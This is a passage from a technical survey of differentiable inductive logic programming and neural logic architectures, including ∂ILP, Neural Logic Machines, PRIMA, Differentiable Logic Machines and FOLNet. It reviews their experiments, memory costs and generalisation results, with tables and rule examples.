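The hardest task was Fizz, named after a children's counting game, where the system must learn which numbers are multiples of three. It had only the numbers 0 to 6, the fact that 0 is zero, and the successor relation. A successful run found these rules (the names plus2 and plus3 are added here, since the system only numbers its inventions):

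```
fizz(X) ← zero(X)
fizz(X) ← fizz(Y), plus3(Y,X)
plus3(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), plus2(Z,Y)
plus2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The test numbers were 7, 8 and 9. Evans and Grefenstette add that the program works for integers of any size. This is true of the rules, but someone must also raise the number of rounds for larger integers. Deriving fizz(6) takes four rounds, and fizz(999) takes 335. They contrast the program with a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers, which the programmer Joel Grus had trained on the integers from 100 to 1,024. The perceptron failed on the integers below 100 in every run. But ∂ILP found a correct Fizz program in only 10% of runs.

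For Buzz, the multiples of five, the paper reports a success rate of 30% in the text and 14% in the table of results. In both cases the system received plus2 and plus3 from the earlier Fizz task as background facts, so it only had to combine them into "plus five" rather than learn from scratch.

The same experiments compared the product with the other two t-norms and also tested combining old and new values by taking their maximum. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for a few tasks, with averages over all 20 tasks.

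| Task | Product | Minimum | Łukasiewicz | Product, joined by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes on a cycle | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Even and odd numbers | 100 | 44 | 52 | 34 |
| Grandparent | 96.5 | 61 | 0 | 96.5 |
| Buzz | 14 | 35 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Fizz | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Average of all 20 | 84 | 74 | 46 | 77 |

The product t-norm did at least as well as the others on every task except Buzz. Łukasiewicz never succeeded on five tasks, which is unsurprising because it is flat on half of its inputs.

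Failed runs usually end in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss even though a much better solution exists. Evans and Grefenstette say this matters little in practice, because the user can run the system, say, 100 times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. Even at a success rate of 10%, the chance that all 100 runs fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Choosing by training loss would normally risk overfitting, but they argue that it is safe here because ∂ILP can only learn rules that treat all objects alike.

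However, a rule that treats all objects alike can still be wrong. In the Son task, which the system solved in every run, one solution counts X as a son of Y if Y is X's father and X is male, and counts X as male if X is somebody's brother or father. It therefore misses any son who is nobody's brother or father. Picking a different run would not have helped, because the background facts contained no better evidence that someone is male.

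### Wrong labels and missing pairs

Traditional ILP requires rules that fit every example, so a single wrong label can rule out the intended program. ∂ILP minimises an average loss, and it cannot write a rule for one exceptional object. Evans and Grefenstette tested its tolerance of wrong labels on six tasks by swapping a share of the positive and negative labels and leaving them swapped throughout training. With 5% of labels wrong, the test error stayed at zero on all six. With 10% wrong, they report perfect answers on five, but their table lists zero error for only four, with 0.005 for graph connectedness and 0.065 for Son. With 20% wrong, the mean squared errors ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

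Another experiment tested compositional generalisation. The system received two images of handwritten digits and had to decide whether the left digit was less than the right one. A separately trained image classifier, which stayed fixed, supplied the digit probabilities. Evans and Grefenstette withheld whole pairs of integers from training. If they withheld (2,4), no training example had an image of a 2 on the left and an image of a 4 on the right.

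A multilayer perceptron given the same classifier's outputs solved the task reliably when it had seen every pair, but did worse as more pairs were withheld. ∂ILP still solved the task with 70% of the pairs withheld, except in some runs that failed because of bad starting weights, which happened whatever the proportion withheld. Its solution makes each number less than its successor and then chains these facts together, so 2 < 3 and 3 < 4 give 2 < 4.

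The comparison is somewhat uneven because ∂ILP was given the successor facts, which already contain the order of the digits, while the perceptron had to learn that order from the training pairs. The experiment shows how well recursive rules work with the right background facts, but not how much of the advantage came from the architecture alone.

### The price of listing everything

∂ILP's memory use grows with the number of objects, though its number of weights doesn't. For the path problem, the largest intermediate arrays hold about 3 × N × n × 464 numbers, where n is the number of objects and N the number of ground atoms. That is about 184,000 numbers for four objects. For 100 objects it is 2.8 billion, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each, even though the learned program would be the same two rules. This is why Evans and Grefenstette tested only small problems and limited predicates to at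 most two arguments.

They also limit each rule to two body atoms and each predicate to two rules. In principle these limits exclude no definitions, because an invented predicate can always take over part of a longer one, as plus2 does for plus3, but every invented predicate makes the search harder in practice. In their results, the seven tasks listed with a single predicate to define all succeeded in 100% of runs. Fizz was the only task with three predicates to define.

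Evans and Grefenstette regard the need for templates as the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own. Someone who already knows the answer can easily choose a template that makes the answer simple to find. They tried to automate the choice by trying every possible template, starting with the smallest, but this required a large cluster of machines.

### Learning one predicate at a time

The enumeration of whole rules was the first thing to go. In the system of Campero, Pareja and colleagues (2018), in *Logical Rule Induction and Theory Learning Using Neural Theorem Proving*, every predicate has a vector of numbers, and a rule consists of three more vectors, for its head and its two body atoms. To apply a rule to two facts, the network checks that their objects fit the rule's pattern of variables and then computes

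v = cos(h, p) · cos(b₁, f₁) · cos(b₂, f₂) · v₁ · v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two facts, and f₁ and f₂ are the vectors of their predicates. The rule's vectors are h, b₁ and b₂, and p is the vector of a possible conclusion's predicate. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a rule whose body vector lies between "mother" and "father" would apply partly to both. Training turns the rule's vectors towards the right predicates. Learning a rule therefore means choosing three predicates instead of choosing among dozens of complete rules.

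On 18 of the 20 tasks, the results mostly matched or beat ∂ILP's. Success on even numbers with an invented "plus two" rose from 48.5% to 100%, while Fizz stayed at 10%. But the success rate fell to zero on two graph tasks that ∂ILP solved in about 95% of runs. Campero and colleagues suspect that the correct solution to these tasks occupies a very narrow region, and that training from nearly any starting point outside it ends in a local minimum. They also report 70% for Buzz against 35% for ∂ILP, but the 35% comes from ∂ILP with the minimum t-norm.

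The gains are less clear than they look because the templates provide more of the solution than ∂ILP is given, by fixing the position of every variable. For the predecessor relation, the template F(X,Y) ← F(Y,X) already swaps the arguments, so only the predicate "successor" has to be found, whereas ∂ILP also has to discover the swap.

### Doing without templates

DFOL removes the task-specific templates. In *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022) list every atom that a rule's body could contain, given a small set of variables, and train a matrix with one row per rule and one column per atom. The weights in a row should add up to 1. If a row gives ½ to mother(X,Z) and ½ to father(Z,Y), the weights of the true atoms total 1 only if both atoms are true, and a sigmoid centred at 1 serves as a soft test for this. Extra loss terms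 push the rules towards a standard shape, in which a chain of body atoms connects the variables of the head.

DFOL also needs only one round of inference in training. Its training facts include the positive examples, so they already contain the body atoms that a recursive rule such as "less than" would otherwise need earlier rounds to derive. After training, the program tries a range of cut-offs on each row and checks the resulting rules against the data. In the small benchmarks it keeps only rules that never derive anything false from the training facts. Some of the system's precision therefore comes from this symbolic check rather than from gradient descent.

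Gao and colleagues report correct programs for 20 of 22 benchmarks, each learned within an hour on an ordinary processor. DFOL ran out of memory on the Husband and Uncle benchmarks because it lists every assignment of objects to variables, and four variables over 100 objects can have 100 million assignments. They measure accuracy as the share of positive test examples that the rules derive, so a false conclusion about the test data would not lower it.

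### A graph in place of a tensor

Much of the memory in tensor-based systems holds combinations that no rule uses. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, 2023) presents NEUMANN, a system for reasoning about images that stores a graph instead. The graph has one node for each ground atom and one for each ground rule, with edges from each rule's body atoms to the rule and from the rule to its head. In each round, the atoms send their values to the rule nodes, which multiply them and send the weighted results to the heads.

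Shindo and colleagues prove that memory then grows with the number of ground atoms plus the number of ground rules, whereas they say that in earlier systems it grows with the product of the two. The path program has 32 atoms and 80 ground rules, so the product is 2,560, while the graph has 112 nodes and 224 edges.

The saving also lets NEUMANN use function symbols, which Datalog excludes, and therefore lists. To find rules, NEUMANN starts from very general ones and repeatedly makes them more specific. It scores all current candidates with a single gradient calculation, since a rule that would reduce the loss has a large negative gradient. The user still restricts the search by declaring which predicates may occur where. Evans and Grefenstette consider such declarations more restrictive than their own templates.

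On four kinds of artificial images with coloured shapes, NEUMANN and αILP, an earlier tensor-based system, both learned rules that classified every test image correctly. NEUMANN used less memory, as its graph was between 3% and 76% of the size of αILP's tensor. A larger test measured deduction rather than learning, because Shindo and colleagues supplied the rules. It asked questions such as which colour would be second from the left if someone removed the grey object, and involved about 149,000 ground atoms and 1.1 million ground rules. αILP ran out of memory, while NEUMANN answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

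### Rules that branch

Systems that scale to large collections of facts usually save memory by allowing only chains, where each body atom leads from one variable to the next. Many ordinary concepts don't fit. Two people are full siblings if they have the same mother and the same father:

```
full_sibling(X,Y) ← mother(Z,X), mother(Z,Y), father(W,X), father(W,Y)
```

Here the variables form a ring, from X through Z to Y and back through W. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) presents a learner for rules of this kind. The learner has a slot for every pair of variables, so four variables give six slots. A softmax in each slot chooses a predicate, its inverse, or "always true", which is equivalent to leaving the slot empty. The sibling rule fills four slots and leaves two empty.

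To evaluate a rule, GLIDR scores how well each object fits each variable. Each slot connects two variables and passes to each one scores for which objects are compatible with the other's current candidates. Each variable then takes the minimum of the scores it receives for each object. The rule fails if any variable has no candidates left. This procedure can be exact if the rule has no cycles and there is a definite choice in each slot. If the rule has cycles, the procedure can wrongly accept it, because every pair of neighbouring variables may be compatible even though no single assignment satisfies all the pairs at once.

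Johnson and colleagues report that GLIDR clearly outperforms earlier rule learners at filling in missing links in knowledge graphs, large networks of facts about entities. It is also competitive with methods that learn a vector for each entity, but it is slow. On Freebase15k-237, a standard benchmark, predicting the missing second entities took about 40 hours on four large graphics processors. GLIDR also drops repeated deduction. A rule may mention its own head predicate in its body, but GLIDR looks that atom up among the known facts instead of deriving it in an earlier round. It could therefore use the recursive path rule to extend a path already among the known facts, but not to build a long path from edges alone.

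### Rule learners that use no gradients

Symbolic systems have solved ILP problems for decades by searching directly for rules, and they are the natural comparison for ∂ILP. Metagol was the leading one when ∂ILP appeared. Under the same limit of 24 hours per task, Metagol solved 17 of the 20 tasks, while ∂ILP solved all of them in at least some runs. Metagol failed on the other three because a recursive rule pattern went into an infinite loop when the data contained a cycle. However, Metagol could learn a chess strategy that needs predicates with three arguments, which ∂ILP does not allow. Evans and Grefenstette warn against drawing strong conclusions from the task counts, because the two systems need different templates and Metagol's specify more of the answer.

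Gradient descent may add little on problems this small. For the path problem, each of the 464 weights stands for a complete program, and ∂ILP already calculates the conclusions of all 464 in every round. One could instead run each program exactly and keep the one with the fewest errors, which would also cope with a few wrong labels. Gradients become useful when there are several predicates to define, because the number of possible programs then grows much faster than the number of weights. With 464 candidate definitions for each of three predicates, there would be 1,392 weights but about 100 million programs. However, gradient descent failed most often on Fizz, the only task with three predicates to define.

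Symbolic learners have better ways to search than trying every program. Evans and Grefenstette start from a version of the problem that gives each candidate rule an on-off switch, and a standard solver looks for a setting that derives all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. ∂ILP replaces the switches with weights. More recent symbolic systems keep these choices discrete. According to Johnson and colleagues, Popper and related learners turn rule learning into a problem for high-performance logic solvers, so they benefit whenever those solvers improve. Unlike most differentiable learners, some symbolic systems also handle lists, numbers, recursion and predicates with many arguments.

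Tolerance of wrong labels, one of the main arguments for ∂ILP, no longer separates differentiable learners from symbolic ones so clearly. The symbolic learners Metagol and Popper could not handle noise at first, but later extensions reduced this problem. Johnson and colleagues find that symbolic learners still struggle with very large and noisy sets of background facts, and that their speed depends heavily on how well the user restricts the search. Differentiable learners have a firmer advantage when the facts come from images or other continuous data, because they can pass their error back through the rules to the network that reads the data, and so train both together. Symbolic systems mostly need data that has already been converted to symbols, though some now accept probabilities.

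## Learning rules that are never written down: Neural Logic Machines

The learners described so far produce rules that a person can read, but they need templates, restricted rule shapes or long searches to do so. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019) gave up this readability in *Neural Logic Machines*. Their network, the NLM, has no list of candidate rules. Small neural networks replace AND, OR and NOT, and the connections between them handle variables, "there exists" and "for all". The NLM stores any rules it learns in its weights.

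### One tensor for each arity

An NLM stores facts in a separate tensor for each arity, from zero up to a maximum B, which is usually two or three. The arity-zero tensor holds facts about the whole problem, the arity-one tensor has a row of numbers for every object, the arity-two tensor has a row for every ordered pair of different objects, and so on. Each number is the truth value, between 0 and 1, of one predicate. The later language model FOLNet has a similar design with arities one and two.

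The first tensors hold the given facts. Each layer then computes new tensors, with eight predicates per arity in the experiments. These predicates have no names, and training determines what they mean. To compute the new predicates of arity r, a layer performs four operations.

1. Expansion takes the predicates of arity r − 1 and adds a variable that makes no difference. Red(X) becomes a predicate of X and Y with the same value for every Y.
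2. Reduction takes the predicates of arity r + 1 and removes their last variable, once with the maximum over all objects ("there exists") and once with the minimum ("for all").
3. Permutation puts the arguments in every possible order, so the values for (a,b) appear next to those for (b,a).
4. A small network turns all the numbers for one tuple of objects into eight new values. It has the same weights for every tuple of that arity.

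In the experiments, this small network had no hidden layer, so each new value was a sigmoid of a weighted sum. That is enough to compute AND, as in LatentGamma's body matching, but not "exactly one of x and y", which needs two layers.

### How to find a moveable block

Dong and colleagues illustrate the operations with the blocks world, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks. A block is moveable if it is not the ground and nothing is on it:

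```
Clear(X)    ← for all Y: not On(Y,X)
Moveable(X) ← not IsGround(X), Clear(X)
```

Suppose block a stands on the ground g and block b stands on a. Then On(a,g), On(b,a) and IsGround(g) have the value 1, and everything else has the value 0.

Reduction can only remove the last variable, but the variable to remove, Y, comes first in On(Y,X). Layer 1 therefore swaps the arguments, and its network for pairs then computes a new predicate N(X,Y), meaning "Y is not on X". Its network for single objects copies IsGround so the next layer can use it. In layer 2, reduction takes the minimum of N(X,Y) over Y, which gives Clear(X). The network for single objects can then compute Moveable(X) as σ(20·Clear(X) − 20·IsGround(X) − 10).

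| X | N(X,Y) for the other objects | Clear(X) | IsGround(X) | Moveable(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 for a, 1 for b | 0 | 1 | σ(−30) ≈ 0 |
| a | 1 for g, 0 for b | 0 | 0 | σ(−10) ≈ 0 |
| b | 1 for g, 1 for a | 1 | 0 | σ(10) ≈ 1 |

The weights here are hand-picked, and training would have to produce equivalent ones. Another block would add a row to the table but not change the weights.

The recursive path rule also takes two layers. The first expands edge(X,Z) and path(Z,Y) to triples and joins them with AND, and the second takes the maximum over Z. But each layer of an NLM has its own weights, so the network has to learn the rule again for every round of deduction, just as a standard transformer would. Dong and colleagues prove that a large enough NLM can carry out forward chaining, but only for rules without recursion, so a recursive definition has to be unrolled into a fixed number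 of copies. The architecture therefore builds in only part of a logical inductive bias, because it treats all objects alike but does not favour applying the same rule repeatedly.

### What grows with the number of objects

In a layer with maximum arity three and eight predicates per arity, the network for pairs receives 8 values from expansion, 8 from the previous layer's pairs and 16 from reduction, which supplies both a maximum and a minimum for each predicate of triples. It takes these 32 values for both argument orders, making 64 inputs. With eight outputs, the network has 512 weights and 8 constants, regardless of the number of objects.

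The amount of computation does depend on the number of objects, because the layer applies these weights to every tuple. Ten objects form 720 ordered triples, 50 form 117,600 and 100 form 970,200. Computation grows as mᴮ, where m is the number of objects. Higher arities also increase the number of possible argument orders, from 6 for triples to 24 for quadruples. Dong and colleagues suggest a practical limit of about 1,000 objects.

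### Tests on larger problems

Dong and colleagues trained NLMs on small problems and tested them on larger ones. In the family tasks, the network received the father, mother, son and daughter relations and had to derive others. In the graph tasks, it received the edges and, where relevant, the nodes' colours. In the table's last three tasks, it chose one action at a time, which meant swapping two numbers, moving to a neighbouring node or moving a block to match a target arrangement. The last column shows how many of ten training runs, with different random seeds, succeeded.

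| Task | Objects in training | Objects in largest test | Layers | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father, has a sister, grandparent | 20 | 100 | 4 | 10 each |
| Uncle | 20 | 100 | 4 | 9 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 20 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Next to a red node | 10 | 50 | 4 | 9 |
| Path of at most 4 edges | 10 | 50 | 4 | 10 |
| Path of at most 6 edges | 10 | 50 | 8 | 6 |
| Exactly one outgoing edge | 10 | 50 | 4 | 10 |
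| Exactly two outgoing edges | 10 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Sorting | 4 to 10 | 50 | 3 | 10 |
| Path finding | 3 to 12 | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| Blocks world | 2 to 12 blocks | 50 blocks | 7 | 4 |

The NLM scored 100% on every task at the larger size. These scores must come only from successful runs, since six of the ten blocks-world runs never passed the final training test. To count as successful, runs on the other two action tasks also had to pass such a test, while runs on the family and graph tasks had to reach a very low training loss. Maternal great-uncles are rare in small random families, and training on families of up to 30 people raised the number of successful runs on that task from two to five.

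The action tasks used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for finishing and a penalty of 0.01 per move. An untrained network almost never finishes a large blocks-world problem by chance, so Dong and colleagues used a curriculum of eleven lessons, which started with two blocks and added one per lesson up to twelve. After each round of training, the network was tested on new problems from the three most recent lessons. The pass mark rose by half a percentage point per lesson, from 95% in the first to 100% in the last. The program also sorted the test problems into solved and failed ones and drew further training problems from both groups, so that the network kept training on the kinds of problems it had failed.

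The blocks-world network had two more aids. It learned to predict whether a move was valid and what effect the move would have. Dong and colleagues also paired each block's current data with its data in the target arrangement at the output, so the network did not have to learn that both described the same block.

### Larger problems, but not longer deductions

The neural baseline was a memory network, a 2015 design that stores facts in a list and looks them up over several steps. Its accuracy on "has a father" fell from 99.9% with 20 people to 59.8% with 100, and it never completed a blocks-world problem. It could sort 50 numbers in 90% of cases, but needed 987 swaps on average, against the NLM's 45. The memory network had to recognise each object by a binary number that served as its name, while the NLM's tensors keep the objects separate automatically. The comparison shows that this arrangement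 helps a great deal, but it did not test a transformer. ∂ILP also scored 100% on the family and graph tasks, except for "exactly two outgoing edges", which needs predicates with three arguments.

The tests are strong evidence that Neural Logic Machines generalise to larger problems, but weak evidence that they generalise to longer deductions. Dong and colleagues chose the number of layers for each task by hand, and larger test problems did not need longer deductions. For example, checking for a path of at most six edges takes no more steps of deduction in a large graph than in a small one. In path finding, the start and target were up to five edges apart in training but only four apart in the test.

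In blocks world, the NLM needed 84 moves on average for 50 blocks, but it chose each move with a fresh pass through the same seven layers, so a long solution did not require a long deduction. A tall tower does not require one either, because the input gives, for every pair of blocks, which is higher and whether they are in the same column. The network can therefore check whether any block under X is in the wrong place by taking one maximum over all blocks. If the input gave only which block rested directly on which, the network would have to work down the tower step by step, and seven layers would not be enough for tall towers.

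### What arity and depth make possible

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks* that an NLM with maximum arity B and enough layers can express any first-order logic formula with at most B variables, including formulas with counting quantifiers such as "at least three objects". An NLM with maximum arity B − 1 cannot express some of these formulas, however many layers it has.

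Detecting a triangle in a graph requires a network of arity at least three. Two separate triangles and a single hexagon both have six nodes, each with exactly two neighbours, so a network of arity two cannot distinguish the two graphs, however many layers it has. A network of arity three can, because it can check all three edges among a group of three nodes.

A higher arity can also reduce the number of layers needed. Consider checking whether a path of at most k edges connects two marked nodes. A network of arity two can spread a mark from one node to its neighbours, one edge per round. Luo and colleagues prove that, at this arity, the number of layers must grow in proportion to k. Their proof uses two separate chains of nodes, with one marked node at an end of the first chain and the other at the far end of either the same chain or the second one. The network cannot distinguish the two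 cases until it has enough layers for information from the two marked nodes to meet in the middle of a chain. A network of arity three can join two paths end to end, doubling the length covered in each round, so six rounds cover 64 edges, but it has to compute on all triples of nodes.

Luo and colleagues conjecture that, for numbers of limited precision, letting the depth grow faster with the size of the graph always makes more problems solvable. This is false with unlimited precision, because extra layers stop helping once the depth reaches the order of nᴮ⁻¹ for n nodes.

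Their theorem on generalisation also assumes limited precision. If each number in the network can take only finitely many values, and combining more objects never creates new values, the network can represent only finitely many functions. Each wrong function makes a mistake on some finite graph. So if the architecture can express the correct function, there is a size N such that a network with no errors on any graph up to size N is right on graphs of every size.

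The theorem requires training on every possible graph up to size N, but it gives no value for N. There are about 35 trillion undirected graphs with just ten nodes, and Luo and colleagues used 800 training examples per problem. The good results below therefore depend partly on something the theorem does not cover, either gradient descent or the simplicity of the tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy at the training size and at the larger test size.

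| Network | Grandparent, 20 → 80 people | Contains a triangle, 10 → 30 nodes | Path of at most 4 edges, 10 → 80 nodes | Path of any length, 10 → 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arity 2, maximum | 82% → 66% | 51% → 49% | 91% → 51% | 89% → 67% |
| Arity 3, maximum | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Arity 3, sum | 100% → 36% | 100% → 81% | 100% → 78% | 100% → 88% |

The bottom row shows how much performance depends on the reduction operation. If reduction adds values instead of taking their maximum, its outputs grow with the number of objects, and the next layer receives numbers far outside the training range. Adding makes counting easier, but that is of little use if the network fails on larger graphs. Even when a network can represent a rule, training may not find it. A network of arity four can in theory detect four nodes that are all connected to one another,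 but with the maximum it reached only 82% on ten-node graphs.

The last column is the closest these experiments come to depth generalisation. For paths of any length in a graph of n nodes, Luo and colleagues applied one layer, with the same weights, between 2 log n and 3 log n times. An 80-node graph therefore got nearly twice as many rounds as a ten-node graph. The original NLM lacks this repetition. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but paths in random graphs are often short, and they do not break the results down by path length, so it is unclear how much longer the deductions were.

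### PRIMA: choosing which operations to run

An NLM performs every expansion and reduction in every layer, whether or not the problem needs them. *PRIMA* (Lyu, Liu and Chen, 2022) adds a planner that switches operations on and off. Before each layer, the planner takes the current tensors as input and outputs a yes or no for each expansion, each reduction and each direct connection within an arity. Because these choices are discrete, Lyu and colleagues train the planner by reinforcement learning. The reward increases with the accuracy of the final answer and decreases with every operation the planner switches on.

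Good combinations are hard to find. With two standard reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and PPO, no run succeeded on any task. The planner worked when Lyu and colleagues trained it with MuZero, a game-playing algorithm that looks ahead through a tree of possible choices. The trained system runs without the tree search.

One PRIMA network learned eight of the family and graph tasks together, with an extra input to identify the task. It scored 100% on all of them, both at the training sizes and with 50 nodes or 100 people. At least 90% of runs succeeded on each task, including maternal great-uncle, on which only 20% of NLM runs succeeded. It also needed less computation per answer than an NLM. Training took 13 to 14 days, compared with 4 to 5 for a multi-task version of the Differentiable Logic Machine, a related system described below. PRIMA has a fixed number of layers, four in these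 tests, so the planner can reduce computation but cannot extend a deduction beyond those layers. Users can see which operations were active, but the rules remain hidden in the weights.

### Differentiable Logic Machines: making the rules readable again

Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, keep the NLM's tensors, expansions, reductions and permutations but replace its small networks with explicit logic. Each new predicate in their system, DLM, is an AND or an OR of two inputs. For AND, the formula is

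new predicate = (Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ) · (Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)

where the Pᵢ are the available predicates, and w and v are two sets of softmax weights. For OR, DLM uses the probabilistic sum. Some inputs appear in negated form, as 1 − x, and the constants "true" and "false" allow a layer to pass a predicate on unchanged. If w puts all its weight on "not IsGround" and v on Clear, the result is exactly the rule for Moveable.

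The system of Zimmer and colleagues, like that of Campero and colleagues, learns a rule by choosing a predicate for each slot instead of choosing a complete rule from a list. With 20 available predicates, two slots need 40 weights, whereas giving a weight to every pair of different predicates would take 190. After training, Zimmer and colleagues keep only the predicate with the largest weight in each slot, which leaves an ordinary logic program.

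This works only if the weights end up close to 0 or 1. During training, Zimmer and colleagues add random noise to the softmax and randomly disable parts of the network, reducing both over time. They also gradually lower the softmax temperature, which pushes each slot towards a single choice. Across the family and graph tasks, 95% of runs produced a readable program with perfect test results, compared with 58% without the noise.

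DLM matched the NLM's perfect scores and often trained more reliably. The share of successful runs rose from 20% to 70% for maternal great-uncle and from 60% to 90% for paths of at most six edges. Part of the gain may come from depth, since DLM had nine layers for both tasks and the NLM had four and eight. Extracted programs also need less memory, because the computer can skip every predicate the answer does not depend on. On the grandparent task, the NLM's memory use rose from 820 megabytes for 50 people to 6,093 for 100, close to the eightfold increase expected from cubic growth. DLM needed 1,002 megabytes for 100 people.

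Readable rules were much harder to obtain for the action tasks. When the rules did not have to be readable, DLM solved sorting, path finding and blocks world perfectly. With readable rules it still sorted perfectly, but it found the path in only 72.8% of ten-node graphs and 24.4% of 50-node graphs, and reinforcement learning produced no working rules for blocks world. The curriculum contributed to this, because once the weights had settled on readable rules for small problems, they were too rigid to adapt to larger ones. Zimmer and colleagues did extract a good blocks-world program by having DLM imitate a working player, but this took a stack of four eight-layer DLMs. In the 2023 journal version, they present this stepwise stacking as a general way to learn deep programs.

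For grandparents, the extracted program contained many repetitions. It simplifies to the following, where IsChild(X,Y) means that Y is a child of X and IsGrandparent(X,Y) means that Y is a grandparent of X:

```
IsChild(X,Y)       ← IsSon(X,Y) or IsDaughter(X,Y)
IsGrandparent(X,Y) ← IsChild(Y,Z), IsChild(Z,X)
```

This is the right definition. But the nine-line program that Zimmer and colleagues print for "has a father" reduces to the rule that a person has a father if that person has a mother. It scored 100% on family trees of 20 and 100 people, evidently because the randomly generated trees give everyone either both parents or neither. Anyone who simplifies the program can see the mistake, but a test on even larger trees from the same generator would not have revealed it.

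## FOLNet and the reading of attention as deduction

The networks described so far start from tables of facts, but a language model starts from text. FOLNet (First-Order Logic Network), which Chen developed at Tencent AI Lab, applies forward chaining to text. It treats the tokens of a passage as objects and the processing of the passage as a series of deductions about them. The work also led to the claim that self-attention in ordinary transformers consists of two of FOLNet's logical operations. If that is true in a strong sense, transformers already have much of the logical inductive bias, and a special architecture adds less than it seems to.

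### Text as a set of atoms

FOLNet starts from facts that can be read directly off the text. TokenID₅(x) means that token x is entry number 5 in the vocabulary, and RelDist₃(x,y) means that y comes three positions after x. The conclusions it has to derive depend on the task. In question answering, it has to derive AnswerStartsAt(x) for the token x where the answer begins.

FOLNet's intermediate predicates have no names. Like the Neural Logic Machine, FOLNet keeps one vector for each object and another for each ordered pair of objects. In the base model, a token's vector has 768 numbers, which serve as unary atoms, and a pair's vector has up to 64, which serve as binary atoms. Each number u is a logit representing the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 5 means more than 99%, and changing the sign negates the atom. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones,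 which corresponds to one round of forward chaining. The base model has 12 layers and the large one has 24.

A fully general layer would let every pair of tokens influence every other pair. With 128 tokens and 64 relations, it would need 64² × 128⁴ coefficients, or about 1.1 trillion. Chen therefore allows only the seven operators that multiply two factors, a "kernel" K and a "premise" v, and sum over one index. Each factor describes a single token or a single pair of tokens.

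| Operator | Formula | Chen's example |
|---|---|---|
| bool | u_hs(x) = Σ_w K_hw(x) v_ws(x) | Edible(x) ← IsMushroom(x), not IsToxic(x) |
| join | u_hs(x) = Σₐ K_h(x,a) v_hs(a) | CitizenOfUSA(x) ← IsBornIn(x,a), CountryIsUSA(a) |
| cjoin | u_hs(x) = Σₐ K_hs(a) v_h(x,a) | as for join, with the two factors swapped |
| mu | u_hs(x) = Σₐ K_h(x,a) v_s(x,a) | HasAJob(x) ← ApplyJobAt(x,a), ReceiveOfferFrom(x,a) |
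| assoc | u_h(x,y) = Σ_w K_hw(x) v_hw(y) | SameStateAs(x,y) ← SanFrancisco(x), LosAngeles(y) |
| prod | u_h(x,y) = Σ_w K_hw(x) v_w(x,y) | GraduatedFrom(x,y) ← Graduated(x), StudyAt(x,y) |
| trans | u_h(x,y) = Σₐ K_h(x,a) v_h(a,y) | GrandFatherOf(x,y) ← FatherOf(x,a), ParentOf(a,y) |

The index h runs over heads, which are groups of features that the layer handles separately, and s and w run over features. The four operators that sum over tokens (indexed by a) first apply a softmax to their kernel. The layer computes every kernel and premise by multiplying the previous layer's vectors by learned matrices. For bool, FOLNet actually uses the same small feed-forward network that a transformer applies to each token.

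The examples are illustrations that Chen made up. Chen did not look for a predicate such as IsBornIn inside the trained network.

### How two operators make self-attention

For each head h, three learned matrices turn the vector of each token x into a query q_h(x), a key k_h(x) and a value v_h(x). Self-attention then takes three steps.

1. Apply assoc, with the query as kernel and the key as premise. The result is r_h(x,y) = Σ_w q_hw(x) k_hw(y), the dot product of x's query and y's key.
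2. Scale these scores and apply the softmax over y, as in any transformer, to get the weights α_h(x,y).
3. Apply join, with these weights as kernel and the values as premise. The result is u_hs(x) = Σ_y α_h(x,y) v_hs(y).

With i for x and j for y, this is the earlier formula for self-attention, hᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. In logical notation, assoc derives a relation from a property of each token, and join uses the relation to derive a new property:

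```
related(X,Y) ← p(X), q(Y)
new(X)       ← related(X,Y), r(Y)
```

A transformer discards the scores r_h(x,y) at the end of each layer, and the next layer computes new ones from the token vectors. FOLNet has a separate branch for pairs, which carries relations from layer to layer. A relation derived in layer 2 is still available in layer 7 without being stored in the vectors of individual tokens. Chen therefore describes the transformer as a FOLNet with one branch and only these operators.

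The other operators also use the pair branch's vectors. Some transformers encode word order by giving each distance between two tokens a fixed learned vector. The operators mu and prod generalise this method, because a pair's vector initially encodes the distance between its tokens but can change as the network derives more about them.

### An AND or an OR?

Chen derives the operators from a rule whose body atoms are independent and have logits v₁, …, vₘ. The probability that all of them are true is a product, which satisfies

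∏ 1/(1 + e^(−vᵢ)) ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−Σvᵢ))

The right-hand side comes from multiplying out the denominators and dropping every term except the first and the last. Chen then uses this upper bound as an approximation, so the logit of a conjunction becomes the sum of its premises' logits. A premise gets weight 1 if it occurs in the rule, −1 if it occurs negated and 0 if it is absent. Averaging over uncertain weights, with a second approximation, gives the matrix product Kv.

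The bound is exact for one premise but poor for several. Two premises with probability 0.9 have logits of about 2.2 each, and their sum corresponds to a probability of 0.99, which is higher than that of either premise alone. The true value is 0.81. If one logit is 5 and the other is −3, the second premise is almost certainly false and the conjunction should have a probability of about 0.05, but the sum of 2 gives it 0.88. Adding logits is a weighted vote, so one strong premise can outweigh a false one. Any t-norm would give at most the value of the weaker premise.

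Chen also derives a function for the step from body to head, u = ln(1 + 2eᶻ), where z is the body's logit. It is never negative, because a rule whose body is false leaves the head undecided at 50%. The operators in the table omit this function. Chen justifies the omission by reading the arrow as "if and only if", which means the rules are no longer strictly Horn clauses.

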